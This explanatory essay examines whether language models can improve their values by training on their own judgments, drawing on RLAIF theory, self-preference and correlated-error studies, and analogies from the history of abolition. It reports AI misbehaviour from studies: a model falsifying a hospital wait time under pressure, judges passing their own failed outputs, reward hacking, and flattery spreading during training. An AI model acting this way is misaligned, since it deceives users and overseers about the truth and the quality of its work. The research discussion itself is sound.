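On tasks with right answers, language models can often improve by training on their own judgments. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that models are often better at checking answers than at writing them. A model can therefore write many answers, pick out the ones it rates highest and train on those. Huang and colleagues call this sharpening. It creates no knowledge, but the model no longer has to search through many attempts to find a good answer. The simplest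 version works well only if the model is already reasonably likely to produce good answers, although Huang and colleagues prove that a version which deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this requirement.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much models can gain this way. They had each model write 128 answers to every question and check them, then compared the accuracy of the answers that passed with the accuracy of all the answers. On small sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model got 9 percent right, and its own checking raised this by 17 percentage points. Smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing, apparently because they couldn't check a sudoku reliably. A model can't recognise the right answer to a trivia question if it never learned the fact, and on trivia the largest model got 41 percent right and gained less than one point from checking.

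These models dated from 2024 or earlier, and the tasks had answer keys, which moral questions lack. We therefore need a separate reason to think a model's moral judgments are better than its conduct.

### The latent value hypothesis

Young's reason is that internet text contains a great deal about human values, including ethical arguments, content moderation and safety advice. A model learns much of this in pretraining but uses little of it when writing, because its task is to produce likely text and most text has nothing to do with ethics. When a prompt asks which of two answers is less harmful, the model draws on that knowledge. Training on the resulting judgments then teaches the model to act on it. Young calls this the latent value hypothesis.

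Young states the idea mathematically. A model represents a prompt x and an answer y internally as a long list of numbers, h(x, y). We can picture this list as a point in a space with many dimensions, where each direction is one way answers can differ. The product h · v measures how far an answer lies along a direction v, and Young uses three such directions.

The true value direction, v*, points towards answers that really are safer:

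S(x, y) = h(x, y) · v* + ε

Here S is the answer's true safety, and ε is the part of safety that the model's representation misses.

The generation direction, w, describes what the model tends to write before the training:

log P_base(y given x) = h(x, y) · w + g(x)

The term g(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so the model favours answers that lie further along w.

The constitution direction, v_c, describes what the model prefers when it judges by the constitution c. Its preferences follow the formula given earlier for preference models, with the score

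r(x, y) = h(x, y) · v_c

Now suppose developers train the model on these preferences with DPO. DPO looks for a policy that gets high scores without moving too far from the original, and a number β sets the penalty for moving. The best policy under that penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and writing λ for 1/β gives

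log P_new(y given x) = h · w + λ(h · v_c) + constant = h · (w + λv_c) + constant

So training moves the generation direction from w to w + λv_c. A weaker penalty makes λ larger, which moves the direction further towards whatever the judge prefers.

The remaining question is whether this makes the answers safer. For small λ, the average representation of the model's answers shifts by about λΣv_c, where Σ is a matrix that records how much the original model's answers vary in each direction. The part of this shift that lies along v* is the change in average safety:

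change in average safety ≈ λ(v* · Σv_c)

Training therefore helps if v* · Σv_c is positive. If the answers vary equally in all directions, this means the angle between v_c and v* is less than 90 degrees. If the model gave the same answer every time, Σ would be zero and even an excellent judge would have nothing to choose between.

### A worked example

Young illustrates this in two dimensions. The first coordinate is safety, so v* = (1, 0), and the second is everything else. The original model has w = (0.1, 0.995), which means that safety hardly affects what it writes. A good constitution gives v_c = (0.95, 0.31). With λ = 1,

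w + v_c = (1.05, 1.305)

Dividing this vector by its length, about 1.675, gives (0.63, 0.78). The model's alignment with v* has risen from 0.10 to about 0.63, where 1 means the two directions are identical.

An adversarial constitution might instead give v_c = (−0.8, 0.6). The sum is then (−0.7, 1.595), or (−0.40, 0.92) after dividing by its length, and the model favours unsafe answers. Young argues that such constitutions must exist because pretraining text includes plenty of approval for deception and violence. A developer could write one by accident, for example by asking the model to be edgy or to avoid preaching.

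Young's abstract requires v_c to match true values better than w does, but his theorem requires only a positive match. For example, a poor constitution with v_c = (0.05, 0.999) is further from v* than w is. Adding v_c to w gives (0.15, 1.994). The safety component rises from 0.10 to 0.15, so average safety rises, as the theorem predicts. But the other component grows more, so alignment with v* falls from 0.10 to about 0.075. Feedback from such a judge therefore makes answers slightly safer but mostly trains the model to do something else.

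The improvement can be large only if v_c is much closer to v* than w is. Young plausibly argues that w is far from v* because little of the training text concerns values. But he only assumes that a constitution with questions about values will produce a v_c close to v*. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) offers some support, noting that RLAIF has worked even when the judge and the policy started from the same model.

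### The ceiling

Even an ideal constitution can't make up for what the representation leaves out. Young measures this with ρ, the correlation between an answer's true safety and the safety that its representation captures. Suppose a judge has to choose between two random answers, and their true safety follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_S. Someone who could see true safety would gain σ_S/√π on average compared with picking at random. The best possible constitutional judge would gain ρσ_S/√π. Its shortfall is therefore

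(1 − ρ)σ_S/√π

If ρ is 0.8, the judge gets 80 percent of the available gain, and collecting more of its judgments won't close the gap.

A larger model may have a higher ρ. Young cites experiments in which Lee and colleagues replaced a large judge with a smaller one, and quality fell by 4 percent. It fell by another 11 percent with an even smaller judge. Young also describes a second ceiling. Even if a model represents a value perfectly, there may be no wording of the constitution that brings it out.

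Researchers have debated whether reinforcement learning in general has a similar limit. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes studies from 2025 which found that reinforcement learning mostly helps a model use abilities it already has. In one study, even random rewards improved mathematical reasoning. These studies concern reasoning, and their findings may or may not hold for values.

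### Do models judge better than they act?

Young reports no new experiments, but others have since tested parts of his account. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared models' moral judgments with their behavior. In one of its 248 scenarios, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes. If she reports less than 30 minutes, the hospital gets a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, answered that Dana should report the true figure. When placed in Dana's role, the model entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

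Reblitz-Richardson then selected the scenarios in which OLMo-3 was at least sometimes tempted. In 19 percent of them, the model usually took the action it had judged wrong. When he removed the pressure, the figure was 10 percent. This difference is borderline significant, but a finer measure based on the model's probabilities shows a clearer one. The model also reasoned before judging but not before acting, which probably explains some of the gap between judgment and action that remains without pressure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gap widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents.

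The gap varies between models in a way that Young's account doesn't predict. Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 acted against its own judgment more under pressure, but Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same pretrained weights, showed no detectable increase. If the gap came only from pretraining, both models should have had it. Later training can evidently widen or close the gap, and a model that already acts on its judgments has less to gain from training on them.

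Both models that showed the gap between judgment and action acted more in line with their judgments when they first reasoned about what was at stake. Compared with restating the situation at similar length, this reasoning lowered the probability of the wrong action by 35 percentage points in Llama and 8 in OLMo-3. The models reasoned before a single choice and were not trained, but this resembles what people mean when they say that reflection helps them act on what they know.

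Reblitz-Richardson also had Claude and GPT models write scenarios in which obeying a written approval rule would let someone else suffer a loss, and he kept 264 of them. Reasoning made all three models he tested less likely to break the rule to protect that person. OLMo-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to obey it, while Llama became more likely to contact the approver, which would come too late to prevent the loss. GPT-OSS-20B chose to protect the person in 54 percent of cases without reasoning and 25 percent with it. Reasoning seems to have brought the models' conduct closer to the written rule, which helps people only when the rule is good. A model that judges by a constitution could have the same problem.

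### One direction or several

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, looked inside models for the moral knowledge that Young's account requires. In OLMo-3, the representation of moral content formed during pretraining, and later training rotated but did not rebuild it. This supports Young's claim that the knowledge is there before any training on judgments. But describing that representation took about three directions rather than one.

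Young also relies on earlier work that found a single direction controlling refusal, even in models without safety training. Reblitz-Richardson found that the direction in the pretrained model only weakly resembled the one in the finished model, with a similarity of 0.155, where 1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated. Most of the refusal mechanism came from later training. Young's hypothesis could still be true, since a model can contain knowledge about harm before it learns to refuse, but it loses one of its main pieces of evidence.

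OLMo-3 also drew on less of its moral knowledge when refusing requests than when judging them. Reblitz-Richardson copied moral content from one request into a matched one, which reproduced 66 percent of the full effect on the model's judgment but only 24 percent of the effect on refusal. This is the kind of unused knowledge Young describes, although the experiment had only 42 pairs of requests. Llama drew on about as much of the moral content for refusals as for judgments, so this too varies between models.

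A model may not use specifically moral mechanisms to make moral judgments. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied 14 open models and found that they judge a theft, a rude remark and a risky shortcut with largely the same internal mechanisms. Adding one direction to a model's internal state shifted all these judgments together. Removing information about which kind of standard applied weakened moral judgments by only 2 to 11 percent in seven of the eight models tested. This is roughly the kind of single direction Young assumes, but it seems to represent good and bad in general. If a constitution activates it, training against harm may also reward answers for being polite or cautious.

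Young relaxes some of his assumptions in the appendices. Safety can be a curved function of the representation, and training then helps when the judge's scores and true safety tend to rise together. There can also be several values, each with its own direction. Suppose the directions for helpfulness and harmlessness are 60 degrees apart and answers vary equally in all directions. A constitution direction picked at random in the plane containing those two directions then improves both values a third of the time. At 120 degrees, this falls to a sixth.

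The derivation doesn't fit values like assertiveness, which a model can have too much or too little of, because pushing the model in one direction helps only until it passes the right amount. Young calls this a "genuine limitation". Many moral virtues seem to work this way too, since a person can be so honest that they are cruel or so cautious that they are useless. The derivation also covers only one round of training with a judge that doesn't change.

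### Flaws that the judge passes on

Critics object that a model training on its own feedback will repeat or even magnify its flaws. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that bias or overconfidence in an AI judge can distort what the policy learns. Song and colleagues found one such bias in models that scored their own answers, most often giving them ten out of ten.

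Young's mathematics shows how this can happen even when training works. In his example, the second coordinate of the generation direction grows from 0.995 to 1.305 while safety improves. If that coordinate represents a preference for long answers, the trained model is safer but writes longer answers, because the judge also scores longer answers slightly higher.

Suppose that a model tends to flatter people, with a component of 0.3 in that direction, and that its judge rewards flattery, with a component of 0.2. When λ is 1, training raises the model's component to 0.5. If the judge neither rewards nor penalises flattery, the model's component stays at 0.3, and it falls only if the judge penalises flattery. Self-feedback training can therefore correct a fault that the model penalises when judging, and strengthen one that it rewards.

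The same is true of a person. A landlord who turns away foreign tenants and sees nothing wrong with it will find that his conduct agrees with his judgment of it. Reflection might help him if he thought the practice was wrong and did it anyway, but here it gives him nothing to correct and may leave him more confident.

A missing value is like a missing fact in Song's trivia questions. Young expects RLAIF to fail on new ethical dilemmas, on the norms of cultures that the training text barely covers, and on changes in values after pretraining. He thinks these cases will still need human feedback. He also admits that the values a model absorbs reflect the biases of internet text. By his definition, the model improves when it moves closer to v*, but nothing in the training shows whether the judge's feedback moves it toward v* or toward something similar.

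### Reaching a moral belief one did not hold before

This may underestimate what thinking can do. The landlord may also believe that nobody should suffer because of where they were born. If he thinks through what that implies, he may conclude for the first time that he should stop turning foreigners away. Lombrozo points out that a conclusion can follow from someone's beliefs without being obvious to them, and that drawing it can change what they do.

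*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general argument for this. The data processing inequality ignores the time and computing power needed to work out what follows from data. Real learners have limited amounts of both, so working something out can let them use information they couldn't use before. Mathematicians learn a great deal by reasoning from axioms. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, became better than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules.

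So the theorem doesn't rule out a model learning something new from its own judgments. But the rules of chess determine who has won, whatever AlphaZero predicted, and a proof is valid or invalid whatever the mathematician hoped. Moral reasoning has no comparable check. The landlord can use logic to discover that two of his beliefs conflict, but he could still decide that his principle was never meant to cover tenants. And if a premise is false, careful reasoning can spread the mistake to new cases.

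A model that reasons before judging could also reach conclusions it wouldn't otherwise reach, and training could make it act on them. Young's equations don't describe this, since they treat v_c as fixed. But the model would still need premises that support the right conclusion. The landlord can reason his way out of his prejudice because he already believes something that counts against it. Another landlord, who thinks foreigners matter less, could reason just as carefully and go on turning them away.

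## Other people as a check on moral error

Other people might notice the landlord's mistake in thinking foreigners matter less, which he won't find by checking his beliefs against each other. A family he turned away can tell him where they slept that winter. His sister can ask why he rented to a man with worse references, and a housing authority can fine him. Some of these people raise objections he wouldn't have thought of, and some know how his policy affects the people it excludes. They also expect an answer, so he can't stop at the first excuse that satisfies him, and they can make it harder for him to continue.

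In a self-feedback loop, nobody else checks the model's moral judgments. If people correct most of their moral mistakes with help from others, the loop's resemblance to solitary reflection is less encouraging than it looks.

### Producing arguments and judging them

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think that reasoning serves mainly to justify ourselves to others and to persuade them, which gives us little reason to look for flaws in our own arguments. In *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, a chapter of their 2017 book *The Enigma of Reason*, they call reason "a biased and lazy producer of justifications". They expect people to be more demanding when they listen to someone else's argument, and to change their minds when it is good.

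In an experiment from the 1970s, students chose between two old comedies, one playing on each side of a partition. A person already sat on each side, and one of the two wore heavy metal braces. The students tended to choose the film that let them sit away from the person in braces. When both screens showed the same film, they avoided that person much less often. Evidently they wanted an excuse to sit elsewhere, and the choice between films gave them one.

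The theory also fits the study Lombrozo describes, in which people often rejected invalid arguments they had made themselves but did not recognise as their own. People seem able to criticise their own arguments, but they do it better when they think the arguments are someone else's.

Mercier and Sperber accept Haidt's picture of the private reasoner but think he underrates argument between people. Someone who loses an argument but keeps their view may have an intuition they can't put into words, or may trust that an expert on their side could have answered. This is often reasonable, but it makes Mercier and Sperber's theory harder to test, because almost any failure to persuade can count as deference to somebody.

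### Slaveholders and abolitionists

Thomas Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal, and he kept nearly two hundred slaves. When he considered emancipation in *Notes on the State of Virginia*, he predicted a race war and claimed that black people's griefs were brief and that they seemed to need less sleep. Mercier and Sperber chose him as an example because he had the intelligence, learning and principles that should have led him to the right conclusion. Like the woman with the chicken, he acted against his principle. He dealt with the conflict by deciding that the people he owned were inferior.

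The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson uses the abolition of slavery to argue that moral inquiry can't be done well in private. In Examining Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a podcast interview, she describes slaveholders who wrote volumes claiming that slaves were better off than free workers in the North, because an owner wouldn't cast them out when the price of cotton fell. Many of them apparently believed it. The best evidence against the claim came from what other people did. Slaves kept escaping north, and free workers weren't going south to ask to be enslaved.

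Opponents of slavery could also reason badly. The French philosopher Condorcet thought women should have equal rights at once because men were violating those rights. He accepted that slavery violated the slaves' rights too, yet he proposed to keep most of them enslaved for decades so that their owners wouldn't face ruin. Anderson takes the difference between these two positions as a sign of bias. She also argues that reflective equilibrium did not clearly favour the abolitionists, since white people on both sides shared racist and authoritarian premises, and both sides could quote the Bible.

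In her account, private argument lacked contention, meaning that people reject the rules others impose on them and make it hard to carry on as usual. Slaves escaped, broke tools and wrote about what their owners had done to them. Abolitionists organised petitions and boycotted sugar. According to *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a University of Bath blog post about one of Anderson's lectures, the slave trader John Newton was deeply religious and had no scruples about his work. He looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade.

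Freed people kept contesting the rules after emancipation. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) describes how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with free labour, and how disputes over its terms shaped what people came to understand by freedom. Many white abolitionists, reasoning from principle, would have accepted less than freed people demanded.

Anderson treats resistance as direct evidence about right and wrong because, as a contractualist, she holds that moral principles are those everyone could agree to live by. Someone who rejects contractualism can still accept the more modest claim that the slaves knew a great deal about slavery that their owners had strong reasons not to learn, and that the owners couldn't have gained this knowledge by thinking harder.

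Mercier and Sperber give more credit to argument. In their history of British abolition, campaigners pointed out that slavery contradicted both Christianity and the liberty the British were proud of. Anyone could have noticed this alone, and for a long time it wasn't enough. Thomas Clarkson then spent years travelling around England to collect testimony about the trade, and former slaves published their life stories. The slavers relied on Edward Long's *History of Jamaica* and said that the trade had to continue because slaves had too few children. In Parliament, William Wilberforce quoted Long's own remark that the slaves with the lightest work had the most children, and replied that owners who treated slaves less brutally wouldn't need the trade. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807. War, economics and international politics also affected the outcome, so it's hard to say how much the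 arguments achieved.

Some slaveholders did change their minds without a boycott or a revolt. George Washington freed his slaves in his will. Furman University's *William Henry Brisbane* describes a Baptist editor in South Carolina who defended slavery in print until he tried to refute the antislavery writer Francis Wayland and couldn't. After moving north and freeing his slaves, Brisbane explained his change of mind to an audience in Cincinnati in *Speech of Rev. Wm. H. Brisbane lately a slaveholder in South Carolina*. Even his change of mind began with someone else's argument, though he encountered it in writing.

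Some victims, such as animals, small children and people not yet born, can't organise to resist. If moral progress required victims to contest their own treatment, laws against cruelty to animals would be hard to explain, since people passed those laws because other people spoke for the animals. Anderson's case is strong evidence that powerful people judge badly when nobody contradicts them, but a single history isn't enough to establish that the contradiction has to come from the victims.

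Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging a moral change by the process that produced it, which offers a way around the lack of an agreed list of correct moral views. If people changed their view through a process that reduces bias, or by trying out a different way of living, we have some reason to think the new view is better. We can judge a training process the same way, without first settling which answers are right.

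### Moral judgment alone and in groups

A few experiments compare moral judgments before and after discussion, and the clearest improvement was among children. Patrick Leman and Gerard Duveen told nine-year-olds about John, who opened a door and broke six cups that he couldn't have known were behind it, and David, who broke one cup while trying to take sweets his mother had put out of reach. Most children thought John was naughtier. When children who disagreed discussed the stories in pairs, they were five times more likely to settle on David, according to Mercier and Sperber. This can count as improvement because adults agree on the answer, though they disagree on most moral questions worth studying.

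Adults can also discuss divisive subjects productively. In Omagh, a town in Northern Ireland where a bomb had killed 29 people in 1998, researchers invited Catholics and Protestants to discuss schools, including religiously mixed ones. The participants learned a good deal about education policy, changed their minds on several points and came to think better of each other.

Discussion among people who already agree can have the opposite effect. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had groups from Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and separate groups from conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even when they gave their views privately, and members of each group disagreed less with each other.

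In a study with Daniel Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein had found a similar effect among about 500 mock juries, which decided how severely to punish companies that had harmed someone. Discussion made juries harsher when the jurors had individually favoured a harsh punishment, and milder when they had favoured a mild one. In 27 percent of the juries, the final sum was at least as high as the highest any juror had wanted beforehand.

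People also go along with groups they think are wrong. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants compared the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. They repeated it about a third of the time, though people answering alone almost never made the mistake. When one actor gave the right answer, the participants' errors fell by about three quarters. Payel Kundu and Denise Cummins ran a similar experiment with moral dilemmas in 2013 and found that people moved towards the actors' verdicts.

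In 2022, Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami made the most direct comparison of individual and group moral judgments. Participants judged dilemmas privately, then in groups of four or five, then privately again. The groups were more willing than their members to accept breaking a moral rule for the greater good. The researchers suggest that being in a group reduces the stress of endorsing such an act. We can't tell from the experiment whether less stress helps people think clearly or helps them approve of something terrible.

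Other people seem most useful as a check when they don't already share the thinker's view and the thinker is willing to listen. Jefferson's neighbours in Virginia were unlikely to correct him on slavery, since most of those with any power owned slaves or wanted to. Anderson (2022), in *Can We Talk?*, warns that people who hear a moral concern as an attack on their own group may refuse to consider the facts.

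### Models judging their own work

It matters for self-feedback training whether models are fair judges of their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested twelve models on tasks where a program could check the result, such as an instruction to write without commas. They looked only at cases where the output had failed, and compared how often each judge passed it anyway:

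ratio = (rate of passing its own failed outputs) / (rate of passing unrelated models' failed outputs)

A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. On instruction-following, all but one judge scored above 1, but only two were clearly above it. The bias was larger on programming tasks, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.78 and GPT-5 about 20. GPT-5 judged 97 percent of all the test results correctly, so a few mistakes about its own code could produce a ratio that high.

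On medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, GPT-5 favored itself over other models by about 4 points out of 100. But Meta's Llama models graded themselves more harshly than they graded others. *UDA* (2025) also found large differences between judges, from one that underrated its own answers by 38 percent to one that overrated them by 90 percent.

Pombal and colleagues had models judge work without labelling who wrote it. In Lombrozo's example, not knowing whose work they were reading made people more critical. But the models still favoured their own work, and those that were better at recognising their own writing favoured it more.

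Self-preference matters in a slightly different way in self-feedback training than when developers rank rival models. Both answers usually come from the same model, so the judge can't favour its own answer over a competitor's, but it can still miss what is wrong with either. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what the judge was supposed to measure, but they didn't train any models to test this.

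A majority vote among five judges from different developers reduced the bias but did not remove it. Including accurate judges helped most, and including judges from different families helped somewhat less.

### Different models, similar mistakes

A second model helps as a critic only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, whereas choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33 percent. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figure was 42 percent, against 13 percent by chance.

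Chance is a low standard here, because exam questions include tempting wrong answers that two humans would often both choose. The more worrying finding is that models from the same company made similar mistakes, and so did the more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A developer who looks for a more capable critic may therefore get one that shares more of the policy's blind spots.

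Kim and colleagues also showed that this distorts grading. When they used one model as the judge and its answers as the key, wrong answers that matched the key were marked correct, so weaker models scored too high. Models better than the judge scored too low because some of their correct answers differed from the key.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. Still, asking all three models evidently gives much less than three independent opinions. None of this research measures moral errors.

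### Two models that reward each other

Models can still correct each other if enough of their mistakes differ. In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) trained two models together, with no shared weights and without using correct answers. Each model wrote twelve answers to a mathematics problem. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the other model's most common answer and 0 if it didn't.

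Yang and colleagues also worked out why this might help. Let p_A be the probability that A answers a given problem correctly, and V(p_A) the probability that the majority of its answers are correct. Simplifying so that all wrong answers count as one answer, they derive

dp_A/dt = q(p_A)(2V(p_B) − 1)

dp_B/dt = q(p_B)(2V(p_A) − 1)

The factor q is always positive, so it affects only how fast a model learns. A gets better if B's majority is more likely right than wrong, and worse if it is more likely wrong than right. A model that learns from its own majority becomes more confident in the answer it already favours, so it ends up right if p starts above 0.5 and wrong if p starts below. Two models that teach each other both end up right if p_A + p_B is above 1.

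Suppose A answers one kind of problem correctly 90 percent of the time and another kind 20 percent of the time, and B has the opposite strengths. Alone, each would learn to get its stronger kind right and the other kind wrong. Together, their probabilities of answering correctly add up to 1.1 on every problem, so each should learn to solve both kinds.

The same result means a partner can do harm. If A starts at 0.6 and B at 0.3, the sum is below 1, so both settle on the wrong answer, although A would have reached the right one alone. Something similar happened to the participants in Asch's experiment who gave up a correct answer.

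Yang and colleagues paired Qwen models from Alibaba with Llama models from Meta, and gave one model in each pair reworded versions of the questions. Average scores on seven tests of mathematics, programming and science rose by 3.0 to 7.9 percentage points. All four models did slightly better than when the researchers trained them with the real answer key.

Training with a partner accounts for only part of that improvement. Averaged over the four models, scores rose from 44.0 to 49.8 percent with a partner, but models that learned from their own majority vote reached 47.9 percent. The partner mattered more when training lasted longer. Learning from their own votes eventually made the models collapse, and by the end of training, a Qwen and a Llama model trained as partners scored about 22 points higher on a mathematics test than the same models trained alone.

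Diversity seems to explain much of the benefit. Before training, exactly one model in a pair was right on about 30 percent of problems when the two came from different families, but on only 19 to 25 percent when they came from the same family. By the end of training, partners agreed on 79.8 percent of problems if they came from the same family, 68.4 percent if they came from different families, and 60.4 percent if they came from different families and the questions were reworded. Over twelve runs, lower agreement went with larger gains (a correlation of 0.88). The critic didn't have to be the stronger model, since a Qwen model with 7 billion weights learned more from a partner less than half its size than from its own votes.

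The models in *Co-RL* never read each other's arguments. They only compare final answers, which is more like questioning two witnesses in separate rooms than like the debates Mercier and Sperber have in mind. *CoMAS* also trains several models together, but its models interact and one of them acts as judge. Xue and colleagues compare this to how people learn through discussion. Even without discussion, Co-RL scored higher on a shared set of tests, with 63.0 percent against 58.9 percent for CoMAS.

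The method also depends on the kind of question. There are many ways to get a mathematics problem wrong and usually one way to get it right, so when two different models agree, they have probably both solved it. But two models might agree that the landlord may turn foreigners away because they learned from the same prejudiced text. Advice on an ethical dilemma also rarely comes down to a short answer that a program can compare with another. Researchers could get around this with yes-or-no questions, and the training would still work, but they would have no answer key for checking whether the models had settled on the right verdict.

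### A written record and a live objector

Self-feedback training may not need a separate critic, because the model has already learned from so many people. Its pretraining text includes the life stories of former slaves as well as the speeches of Wilberforce, and a modern model can argue against slavery better than most people in Jefferson's Virginia could. People also write the constitution, and Anthropic asked outside experts to comment on its current one. If so, much of the checking that other people provide happens before the model judges anything.

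This is a good reply, and it changes the comparison. A person who reflects alone also remembers what others have said, and a written argument can be enough to change a mind, as it was for Brisbane. So we should compare the model with a well-read person thinking in private, not with somebody who has never met a critic. Wide reading is not always enough to correct a moral error, though, since Jefferson was also very well read and continued to enslave people.

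The record is also uneven. It contains both Long's *History of Jamaica* and Wilberforce's answer to it, and something has to determine which one the model draws on. Many slaves had no chance to learn to write, so people like their owners wrote far more of what survives. A constitution can help by directing the model to consider people who are absent, but the model still has to work out what they would say. Condorcet tried to do that for slaves, and his plan for emancipation would have kept most of them in slavery for decades.

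Another person can challenge the particular excuse being made. Suppose a landlord asks a model for a fair way to choose tenants, and it suggests requiring everyone to provide two years of statements from a local bank. The model checks this rule against a principle on discrimination and approves it because the rule doesn't mention nationality. A woman who moved to the country last spring would immediately see that the rule excludes her. The model may also detect the problem, since its training data may include similar rules, but if it doesn't, no one else is involved in the feedback to point it out.

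The model could also write her objection for her. It might then reply that she can provide statements from abroad, and accept its own reply. The woman herself could point out that the rule requires a local bank, or that her old bank closed during the war, and she could keep complaining until somebody changed the rule. Developers can involve people like her, for example by collecting user feedback, but then the model is no longer learning only from itself.

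## When training changes the judge along with the conduct

The woman who can't meet the landlord's bank rule will still object to it after he has applied it for years. His own opinion is less dependable, because by then he may see the rule as normal. A language model training on its own feedback faces this problem more directly, since the updates that change its answers can also change how it judges them. Young's model assumes that the judge stays the same, so it doesn't cover this case.

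### How an update to the answers reaches the judge

In self-rewarding training, one set of weights θ does both jobs. The model uses it to write an answer and then uses it again to grade the answer. Let J be the grade it gives to some particular answer. A gradient update changes the weights by −η∇L, where L is the loss on the answers the model is learning to write. For a small step, the grade changes by about

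change in J ≈ −η(∇J · ∇L)

Here ∇J is the direction of weight change that raises the grade fastest. The grade stays the same only if ∇J and ∇L are at right angles, as they would be if writing and grading used entirely separate weights. Such separation is unlikely in a language model, because both tasks need many of the same weights to read a text and represent what it is about.

What a model uses to judge conduct can still overlap only partly with what guides its own conduct. Liga and colleagues found that models judge a theft and a rude remark with largely the same mechanisms, so training that affects one judgment will probably affect the other. But OLMo-3 drew on only some of its moral knowledge when refusing requests, so training it to refuse more often might leave many of its moral judgments unchanged.

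The formula also doesn't determine whether the judge gets better or worse. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment it got slightly better, and its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7 percent for M1 to 81.7 percent for M3. They intended the judge to change, because they hoped a model that learned to write better would also learn to grade better.

Training a model's character can also change the standards it uses to judge. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score identical stories, and the scores varied with the judge's character. Judges only slightly favoured stories written by a model with their own character, so the change wasn't mainly favouritism. That makes it harder to detect by testing for favouritism.

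With a frozen judge, such as a copy of the model saved before training, the policy's own judgments still change as its weights do, but they no longer affect what it learns.

### What the judge approves and what training changes

A judge reads a text and approves or rejects it. Training then changes the model's weights to make approved text more likely, and many different changes would do this. Suppose the judge approves an answer that tells a landlord to let a foreign family view the flat. Training on it might make the model fairer to foreigners, or it might just make the model more likely to recommend viewings. The judge approved the advice but could not inspect the change in the weights. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, found that training data can pass safety screening and still misalign the model trained on it.

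Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe one way this happens. Give every answer a number s for how much of some trait it shows, such as flattery, and let T be the average of s over all the answers the model might write. Let ω be an answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average of ω over the old model's answers is 1, because probabilities always sum to one. If the update also changes the trait score of an answer by Δs, then the new average is E[ω(s + Δs)], where E means an average over the old model's answers. Subtracting the old average gives

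ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average from one generation to the next. The covariance term, called selection, is positive when the answers that become more likely tend to have more of the trait. The other term, called transmission, covers changes in the answers' trait scores.

Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and an update makes each flattering answer 20 percent more likely and each other answer 20 percent less likely. Then E[ωs] is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, and subtracting the old average of 0.5 gives a covariance of 0.1, so flattery rises from 50 to 60 percent of answers. The increase is the same whether the judge rewarded flattery or something else that flattering answers had more of. Soubki and colleagues call the increase trait hitchhiking when the reward doesn't explicitly target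 the trait.

The first test of the equation used a small artificial setting with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on an answer's quality. During training, a trait more common among good answers spread, and one more common among bad answers declined. The equation reproduced the curves for both traits.

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a user's suggested answer, which was right between 10 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When suggestions are usually right, copying them usually earns the reward, so the model can learn to copy more often. The researchers measured copying by how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the user suggested it than when the user suggested a different wrong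 option. Over 100 updates, the change the equation predicted closely followed the change they measured.

In these experiments the transmission term was zero, because a flattering answer stays flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. But the equation also applies if s is the grade a model gives its own answers, and if training changes the judge, that grade can change while the answer stays the same. Suppose a model's average grade for itself rises from 6 to 7.5 during training, and a saved copy of the original judge gives the new answers an average of 6.5. Then 0.5 points of the rise come from answers that are better by the original standard, and the other point comes from the judge becoming more generous. Anyone who looks only at the model's own grades will see an improvement of 1.5 points.

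Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, mainly wants to know which pressures make misaligned traits spread, so that developers can remove the cause. In self-feedback training, the framework could help separate the traits the judge's criteria were meant to reward from those that spread along with them.

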